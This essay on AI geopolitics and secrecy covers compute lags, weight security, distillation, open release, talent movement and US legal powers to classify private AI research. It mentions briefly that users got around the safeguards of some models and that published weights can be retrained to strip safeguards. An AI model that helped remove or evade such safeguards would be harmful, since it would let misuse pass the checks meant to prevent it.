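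### Why the leaders may stay ahead

The leading companies also benefit from falling costs, and they keep spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its annual growth at fourfold, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If a dollar also buys four times as much progress each year, Anthropic's effective compute grows about 16-fold a year.

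A simple formula turns a gap in compute into a gap in time. If the leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower and the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

*L* = ln *R* / ln *g*

years, provided its own effective compute grows at the same rate. With *g* at 16, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is only ten months behind. Doubling the gap adds three months.

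Fast growth thus lets the leader stay ahead indefinitely, but only by a short time. The lead would lengthen if spending levelled off. With *g* at 4, the same follower would be 20 months behind. These results are rough because the formula treats all compute as training compute, though companies also use it to serve customers and run experiments.

A country with only a short lead in AI can still be much more powerful. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it owned far more chips. If two countries have equally good models but one can run seven times as many copies, that country has more power.

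### Guarding the weights

No outsider can work out the exact numbers in a weight file, so only a leak can expose the file itself. In that respect, the file is much more like a classified document than like the idea behind a cipher.

A company can limit how many employees may copy a model's weights, but to sell access to the model it has to put the weights on every server that answers customers. Their size makes them easier to guard. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, while an answer to a customer takes up a few kilobytes. If a company limits the traffic leaving its servers to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy the model and may be noticed in that time. Anthropic (2025) described such limits in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*.

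RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop an amateur with about $1,000 and a few days. The third should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. To reach that level, a company has to keep copies on a few tightly controlled systems, cut the number of people with access, and assume that an attacker may already be inside. The fifth should stop a leading state that makes the theft a top priority, with perhaps 1,000 experts and $1 billion to spend. RAND thought no company could reach the fifth level at the time without years of work and help from national security agencies.

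Situational Awareness lists what protecting model weights might take: data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, staff with security clearances working in sealed rooms, approval from several people before anyone runs code, and regular break-in tests by the NSA. The servers that run the model would need the same protection as those that train it, which is hard to reconcile with selling answers over the internet to hundreds of millions of people.

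By their own accounts, AI companies are well short of being able to keep out a state that targets them. In 2024 Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on its own scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 would resist a state such as North Korea. The protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025 were meant to resist most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically.

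Security also slows research, and a company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown may lose customers to one that does not. Aschenbrenner argues that the country would still gain, because research at 90 per cent speed with its results protected is better than research at full speed with everything stolen. That is reasonable if the security works. If a determined state could still steal the weights, the United States would have slowed its research and lost them anyway.

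### Theft

The best-known early loss of model weights happened without espionage, after Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online. Meta had no way to control what the recipients did with them.

A thief who gets the weights avoids the whole cost of training but still needs chips to run the model. Controls on chips and on weights therefore support each other, since a country with a tenth of the compute can run only about a tenth as many copies of what it steals. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's model, would do China little good unless it knew how to build the next one. Theft has since become more rewarding because models help to build their successors. By the second quarter of 2026, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's production code, according to *Under the Radar*,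 a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration.

The US government has tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

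### Open release

Many developers publish their models' weights. Customers can then run the model on their own machines without sending anyone their data, and researchers can study it directly. But the developer cannot take the weights back, and anyone who has downloaded them can pass them on or retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

ASML can keep its machines from a buyer by refusing to sell, but a single developer can make a capability available to everyone through open release. Keeping that capability secret therefore requires every developer that has it to hold back. If ten developers had comparable models and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of publishing in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be 89 per cent.

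In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that developers will by default go on to publish highly capable models, and that this would greatly increase the risk of misuse, for instance in making biological weapons. They doubt that defensive technology could make up for this, because some weapons look easier to build than to defend against. They prefer an international system, based largely on control of specialised chips, that could halt dangerous AI development. The falling cost of training is a problem for that plan too, because governments would have to watch for smaller numbers of chips each year.

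### Distillation

A rival can learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) come to 20 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, and learns only what the answers show.

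Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, leaks a model's abilities through use. A popular service answers so many queries that this loss can outweigh the other kinds. A company can close suspicious accounts, limit each customer's queries, or hide the reasoning behind a model's answers. Each measure makes the service worse for honest customers, and a rival can still spread its questions over many accounts.

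On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

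People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The lag formula gives some support to the second view. If the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, the formula predicts a Chinese lag of eight or nine months without any distillation, so a lag of months is not in itself evidence of copying. But the formula assumes that both sides know the same methods, and copying answers may be one way Chinese companies make up for methods they lack. Comparing similar Chinese models trained with and without answers from American models would give much better evidence, but the companies that could do this have little reason to publish the results.

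### Models that companies keep to themselves

Outsiders cannot distil a model that they cannot query. Every leading company has such models for a time, because it spends weeks after training teaching each one to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. The America First Policy Institute estimated that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It expected the gap to widen as companies gave new models to selected cyber-defenders before anyone else. The paper does not explain the two-month figure, which is best read as an informed estimate.

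Secrecy inside a company can also keep information from a government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and its less capable version, Fable 5, after officials learned that users could get around the models' safeguards. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company withdrew both models from everyone in response. The department restored access for trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable four days later. According to some reports, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. The leaked text of the order named only the two existing models, so the order would not have covered a stronger model in use inside the company.

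The institute wants companies to tell the government about any model that matches or beats their best, whatever its stage of development. Its strongest argument is that if a foreign state stole an undisclosed model, it could have better hacking tools than the agencies defending American networks. Telling the government would add insiders who might leak, but a report of a model's abilities reveals far less than its weights do.

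Some strategists hope that countries will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher think this would require security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for states to follow each other's progress. For now, states can follow much of this progress because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in buildings that satellites can photograph. If training needed far fewer chips, or companies hid their best models for longer, governments would have to guess how far their rivals had got.

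## Algorithms and talent: the AI inputs that spread

A company can lock up chips and weight files because they are kept in particular buildings. It has much less control over the ideas it used to train a model, because its engineers know them and take that knowledge wherever they go. An algorithmic insight is an idea that makes AI more capable, or cheaper to train or run, and that someone can explain in words or code.

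DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, published a well-known one in March 2022. Training a language model takes roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

calculations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can have a bigger model or more text, but not both. Most had chosen bigger models. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per weight. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, while the earlier Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. Training them took similar amounts of compute, but Chinchilla did better on most tests and cost less to run. DeepMind needed hundreds of training runs to find the rule, yet one engineer can pass it to another in a sentence.

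### From open papers to withheld methods

For years AI companies published such insights freely. In 2017 Google described the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and in 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the mix of text it was trained on. That had changed by March 2023, when OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. By 2024, according to Situational Awareness, the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. Aschenbrenner expected the gaps between companies to widen as a result, because rivals had been building on the same published methods.

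The companies still publish what their models achieve, though sometimes late. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, at least one in a paper dated 23 September, according to *The Mathocalypse* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). Some of the models stay private, such as the internal OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science in August, according to Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*.

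Outsiders can't measure how much the companies hold back, but news of it gets out. In *Every call* (2026), Aaronson writes that many earlier rumours of mathematical breakthroughs at AI companies turned out to be correct. Rivals can't learn the method from a rumour, but they can learn that the problem has an answer, and Wiener thought knowing that was about half the work.

### How long a lead lasts

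OpenAI previewed its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Unlike earlier models, o1 worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o1 did better when it spent longer on a problem. The company hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 did about as well as o1 on mathematics tests, and DeepSeek published both the weights and the method. The method was to give a model problems with checkable answers, let it try each one many times, and strengthen the reasoning that led to right answers.

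Estimates over longer periods also put the gap at months. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that the best openly available models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. That gap is probably smaller because Meta, an American company, published some of the strongest open models in the earlier years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, they expected the next closest developer to need a couple of years.

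These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test. If American companies keep their best models to themselves for about two months, as the America First Policy Institute estimated, the true Chinese lag may be closer to nine months than seven, unless Chinese companies do the same.

By the lag formula given earlier, the chip shortage alone could explain a delay of eight or nine months. American companies' secrecy about their ideas therefore does not seem to have set China back much further, though the formula is too rough to rule out a few extra months.

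### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science from the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later (张 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). The timing raises the question of whether similar models reach similar results at about the same time.

The conjecture is about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. The determinant of a square table of numbers comes from multiplying sets of entries, one from each row and column, then adding some of the products and subtracting the others. The permanent uses the same products but adds them all. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, while the best known methods for the permanent need millions. The proofs establish that the permanent has no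 comparable shortcut, because the number of steps it needs eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. For a table with *n* rows, each proof gives a minimum number of steps of the form

exp(*c* (log *n*)^*a*)

where *c* is a constant. Anthropic's proof has *a* = 4/3 and OpenAI's has *a* = 5/4. A fixed power *n*^*k* is the same as exp(*k* log *n*), so any *a* above 1 is enough to prove the conjecture, and Anthropic's result is somewhat stronger. To Aaronson the techniques looked similar. Both proofs compress the problem and finish with diagonalisation, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

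Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proofs as independent. The different bounds support this, since OpenAI would probably have matched Anthropic's better result if it had worked from Anthropic's paper. The proofs may resemble each other because models that learn from the same literature try the same approaches, and diagonalisation is an obvious one. But Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, so shared reading may not explain all of the resemblance.

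The four-hour interval is weak evidence of when each company found its proof, because a company can keep a finished proof until a rival publishes or hurry out an unfinished one. The two companies had also announced on the same day, 26 October, that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long some logic puzzles take to solve. Both spoke to the journal *Science* about it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). If each company had picked a release day at random within a month, the chance of a match would have been about 1 in 30, so two matches in a month suggest that the companies were watching each other or coordinating.

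Some results have publicly come from only one company. Aaronson credits Anthropic with proving the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and OpenAI with proving the Unique Games Conjecture. Similar models can reach the same difficult result at nearly the same time, but these cases can't show how often that happens. Estimating the frequency would require a list of the problems both companies attempted, including those they failed to solve.

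### Copying, hints and independent discovery

The race for the atomic bomb shows how hints can speed up discovery. According to the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), the Americans worked out in May 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb, and they kept it secret. The Germans reached the same conclusion that July and the British early in 1941. The Soviet Union learned it from spies in 1943.

The Soviets had also concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. Once Soviet physicists knew this was possible, they reconsidered the problem and almost immediately found the solution, which was to space out lumps of uranium in a lattice.

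OpenAI gave its rivals a similar hint when it announced o1. DeepSeek could not copy o1's hidden reasoning, but it knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so some copying may also have helped.

| Idea | First known | Matched by | Interval | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium as bomb material | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940 | 2 months | Independent discovery |
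| Plutonium as bomb material | United States, May 1940 | Soviet Union, 1943 | Nearly 3 years | Spying |
| Long reasoning by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months | A public hint and DeepSeek's own work, with some copying alleged |
| Proof of VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, the same day | 4 hours between releases | Independent discovery |

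AI tools have added a new way for ideas to pass between rivals. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked for a year on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI researchers then told Buckmaster that an internal model had proved a major result about the equations. He asked whether the model had learned from the pair's Codex sessions, according to a post in *anaguma's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the website LessWrong. An outsider has no good way to tell without OpenAI's training records, because two teams that work on the same problem with the same tools will produce similar work even if neither sees the other's.

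### People who carry ideas

Some knowledge is hard to steal, so a rival that wants it has to hire the people who have it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies could not easily pass on research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Aschenbrenner reports hearing from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

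American laboratories depend heavily on foreign talent. The think tank MacroPolo traced researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. By its count, 47 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Among those at American institutions, 38 per cent had a first degree from China and 37 per cent from the United States.

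The United States grants full security clearances only to its citizens, so a clearance rule for AI research could exclude a large share of these people. The exact share is unknown, because many researchers with foreign degrees have become citizens. The Manhattan Project accepted the risk of foreign staff. Many of its best scientists had fled Hitler, and their flight had also weakened the German programme. Ord calls scientists a tightly constrained resource, separate from money, and notes that scientific work took only 8 per cent of the project's budget. A strict nationality rule would have kept out Fuchs, the most damaging spy, but also Fermi and Szilard. If an American company turned researchers away today, they could work for a foreign one.

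Employees also change jobs often. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. At a constant rate, about 11 per cent of Anthropic's recruits and 18 per cent of OpenAI's leave each year. If 50 people at OpenAI knew the details of a method, about nine would leave within a year, though not all for rivals.

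The law does little to stop researchers from moving to rivals in California, where courts will not enforce non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban such agreements nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule and the commission later dropped its appeal. Britain allows reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff there from joining rivals for up to a year. China allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. A Californian company can still sue a former employee who takes files or discloses trade secrets, but the employee will still remember which experiments failed.

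### When AI does the research

AI systems may make talent less scarce. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds the lowest-weight set of links connecting a network, in time proportional to the network's size. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells. The three academics checked and simplified its work, which required expertise but not a job at an AI company.

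If AI systems replace human researchers, research capacity will depend on how many copies a country or company has the compute to run. The United States has one and a half times as many leading researchers as China, according to MacroPolo, but about seven times as much compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Automation would therefore increase the American advantage, as well as the advantage of companies with many chips over universities with few.

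This will probably happen more slowly in AI research than in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof with little compute. To test an idea about training, a researcher usually has to train a model, so AI research takes compute even when the ideas are openly available.

Automation would also change what a company has to guard. Research taste is now in people's heads, where a thief can't copy it. If a model had that taste, a thief who copied its weights would get the equivalent of the whole research staff. Aschenbrenner most fears that China will steal such a model just as AI research begins to speed up. However, a company could not lose a model to a competitor through resignation, as it can a researcher.

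### The case for locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy rests on the claim that a few ideas will be decisive. In 2024 he expected developers to run short of training text, at which point more compute alone would not produce better models. He thought whoever found a way past this would have an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much compute. He expected the key ideas to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless companies tightened security, but he thought companies could protect them because only dozens of people need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail.

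He was right that security was poor. A Google engineer had copied AI code by pasting it into a notes app and saving it as PDF files, without Google noticing. More recently, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192*, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service where both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged from a leak involving Claude Mythos that Anthropic's security did not seem good enough to guard dangerous capabilities.

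Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as one likely way past the shortage of training text, and DeepSeek published its recipe for it about seven months after his essay. China got the idea even sooner than he feared, but there is no good evidence that China had to steal it.

The lags also provide a test of the figure of 10 to 100 times. By Aschenbrenner's own estimate, better algorithms bring a 3.2-fold gain each year, so a secret that lasts *t* years is worth 3.2^*t* times as much compute.

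| How long the idea stays secret | Equivalent advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 105 times |

To gain a 10- to 100-fold advantage, a company would therefore have to keep its ideas secret for two to four years, and recent lags have been well under one year. How much a lockdown would help depends on how often rivals catch up through leaks. Suppose rivals now take six months on average to match an idea, and a share *s* of their matches comes from leaks. If discoveries and leaks happen at constant rates, stopping every leak would raise that average to 6/(1 − *s*) months. Rivals would need less than seven months if a tenth of their matches came from leaks, and a year if half did. They would need two years only if three-quarters did.

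Nobody knows *s*, which is the main gap in both sides' arguments. A single breakthrough could also be worth far more than an average year's progress, as Aschenbrenner expected.

He cites trading firms as proof that companies can keep valuable secrets even when someone could explain them in an hour. Many of these firms pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, a restriction that an AI company in California would struggle to enforce. Jane Street, the firm he names, sued a competitor in April 2024 over a trading strategy that it accused two former employees of taking.

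### Ord's doubt, and the value of an idea without compute

Ord drew the opposite lesson from the atomic bomb. He concluded that even if an AI group had security like that of Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. At the rate of progress in the table, a lead of that length is worth between 1.2 and 10 times as much compute, so even a two-year lead only matches the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range.

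Recent lags fit Ord's estimate but don't confirm it, because no AI company has had security like that of Los Alamos. Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, with help from communist sympathisers whom a modern spy service might lack. He suspects belief in open technology could also motivate people to help spies. Money might too, and private companies have weaker penalties than a wartime army.

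The Soviet Union took four years after the first American test to explode its own bomb because it had to build plants to produce the fissile material. Using new AI ideas also requires expensive chips, but the barrier is lower. DeepSeek reported spending about $300,000 on R1's reinforcement learning, starting from a base model whose final training run cost about $6 million. A company that already had a good model and a few thousand chips could use R1's method at once, but a laboratory with a few dozen chips could not.

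For companies in between, ideas multiply the effect of the compute they have. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and also lacks a method that makes compute go 3.2 times as far. If the leader's effective compute grows 16-fold a year, the lag formula puts the developer 15 months behind. Stealing the method would cut that to ten months, and only more chips could remove the rest. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes the same point, that stolen ideas matter less if progress comes mainly from making models larger. It adds that even then, copying a large project takes much unglamorous engineering knowledge, which spies can pass on.

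### What secrecy does to decisions

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly for safety. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, whereas one or two months would mean a headlong race. Ord shares the concern but concludes that, if leads are short whatever anyone does, researchers must do safety work alongside their other work rather than leave it until just before the dangerous stage. His advice holds up better against the evidence, since it remains sound even if secrecy works better than he expects. Barnett and Scher rate a secretive national race to build advanced AI as a high risk for war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule, but a low risk for misuse by terrorists.

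Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, object to secrecy because it keeps information from decision-makers. Groves persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly on the bomb would last a long time. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Szilard, who knew the programme from the inside, thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly quickly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case. Military planners did not know how many bombs existed. A January 1946 plan called for 196, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

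Secrecy about AI could lead to the same mistake. A government might take risks because it believed its companies were years ahead, when the gap was seven or nine months. Outsiders can estimate the gap today only because both sides release models for them to test.

Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy damages trust between countries, though they acknowledge that secret talks sometimes help, as when President Nixon approached China. Their strongest examples concern facts that officials needed, such as the number of bombs, rather than how to build one. The America First Policy Institute wants reports on undisclosed models. These reports would give officials such facts without revealing training methods.

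## Whether a government can classify private AI research

If companies' own secrecy gives them a lead of only months, a government might try to lengthen that lead by classifying their research. Governments can classify their own work freely, but private companies now do most of the leading AI research with their own money. The United States has five legal powers that apply to some of this research.

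| Power | Private AI research that it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | Work done for the government or with its secrets | Discoveries that a company makes with its own money |
| Born-secret rule | Nuclear weapons information, possibly including a model's answers | All other AI research |
| Secrecy orders | Inventions in patent applications | Anything a company keeps to itself or simply publishes |
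| Export rules | Sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals, even inside the country | Sharing among Americans, and material already public |
| Contract terms | Companies that want government money | Companies that can do without it |

Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official can't classify a training method that a company invented with its own staff and money. Even where officials can classify a discovery, they first have to find out about it.

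The born-secret rule applies without any official decision. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, think an AI company could break the rule if its model explained how to build a nuclear weapon, even if the model had pieced the explanation together from public sources. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work.

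A person who communicates such information breaks the law only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. In the *Progressive* case, once the government had shown that the article could do harm, the judge largely assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it would. AI companies would find it hard to claim they had no such reason, because several have publicly warned that their models might help people make nuclear weapons.

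The rule might affect open and closed models differently. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only an answer that revealed the forbidden information would be secret. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the filters, and Zhang and Henderson think the file itself might have been secret from the moment training put the information into it. No court has tested this. The rule could stop the release of a particular model, but it would not cover the training methods unless they also revealed something about nuclear weapons.

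### Export rules

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Commerce Department relied on export law for its June 2026 order keeping foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

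The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing over the government's AI testing rules.

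It is unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner asks its AI model a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Some answers might also count as exports, such as instructions for attacking a computer system.

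The argument for treating all use of a model as an export is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that a rival can distil a model by asking it enough questions. The essay answers that engineers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code, the version that people write, from its object code, the version that a computer runs. The rules don't count giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export.

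In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote use, which suggests many members doubted that existing law covered it. A customer sued over the June order, and the department lifted it a week later.

R Street, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical choke points. The June order is a partial exception, because Anthropic held the weights and took both models offline worldwide within hours of receiving a letter. The government could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. Export law also exempts widely available software, so it can more easily stop a company from sharing something with one foreign colleague than control something the company has released to everyone.

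### Contracts and pressure

The government can attach secrecy terms to its contracts, and a company that wants the business has to accept them. A company with hundreds of millions of other customers can refuse more easily than the satellite firms could, but refusing can still harm it. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes this kind of treatment as retaliation for a company's limits on how others may use its technology. Rozenshtein calls the label legally dubious. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the administration's approach to AI haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. The dispute was not about secrecy, but it showed companies how the government might respond if they refuse its terms.

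### The free-speech argument

Congress could pass a law that classified AI research, as it did for nuclear research in 1946. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat enforcement of such a law as a prior restraint, a government order that stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

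Most AI research would fail that test. Suppose a company discovers a way to train models at a third of the cost. Publishing the method would do serious harm only if someone used it to train a dangerous model and someone then did damage with that model. The harm might be real, but it would not be direct or immediate.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Engineers read, discuss and teach training algorithms, as Daniel Bernstein wanted to do with his encryption program. Weights instruct a machine, and nobody discusses a trillion of them one by one, so they resemble object code, which the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to treat as speech.

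The distinction between code's mechanical and expressive parts is sensible, but courts may not accept it. The appeals court withdrew its Bernstein opinion, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Bernstein was also an academic, and courts may give less protection to a company's commercial code. On the other side, critics could argue that because a language model's whole function is to produce language, its mechanical and expressive parts are hard to separate.

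If courts accept the distinction, the government will have the most power over weights, which companies can already guard, and the least over ideas, which spread anyway.

Mark and Scher think the government could more easily defend requiring a licence to release models than banning the publication of research. Courts have allowed governments to license speech when the rules are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict, without proof that either group in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think a similar argument could support limits on models that might help people make biological weapons. They expect courts to be more sceptical of the risk that people lose control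 of AI, and they think Congress would have to pass a law first.

### The atomic precedent

Supporters of classification can reply that the Atomic Energy Act already restricts private citizens' research, and that no higher court has struck it down. Mark and Scher call the Act a ready precedent, comparing chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. They note that no terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, but say only that the secrecy rules may have contributed to this indirectly.

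The 1979 *Progressive* case is a weaker precedent for classifying private AI research than it looks, because the judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had shown nothing comparable, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even one to human survival. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium also explains much of the success in controlling nuclear weapons that people credit to secrecy.

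Enforcement is difficult too, because a trial can expose more secrets than the original leak. Officials often prefer internal discipline, and when they do prosecute, they tend to avoid the Atomic Energy Act. In 2008 prosecutors accused Ben-Ami Kadish of passing an Israeli agent about 150 documents, some containing nuclear weapons data, but they charged him with espionage rather than a violation of the Act.

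An AI version of the Act would also cover far more ordinary work. Bomb designers and hospital physicists need different information, so officials can restrict what the designers use without stopping the hospital's work. But developers use largely the same methods to train a model that writes software and a model that breaks into it, so a born-secret rule for those methods would put much of an industry's daily work behind security clearances.

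### The unpublished testing framework

The US government has asked for early access to companies' AI models instead of classifying their research, and has kept the terms secret. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then let the government use them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

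Officials finished the framework that sets out this arrangement by the deadline of 1 August, but the White House declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. People who attended White House briefings described the contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and it defines neither phrase clearly.
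- During the 30-day review, the company must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

The framework explicitly exempts open models once their developers have released them. Companies outside the meetings still don't know the terms. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The June letter to Anthropic gives other companies a strong reason to volunteer.

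Protect Democracy requested the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

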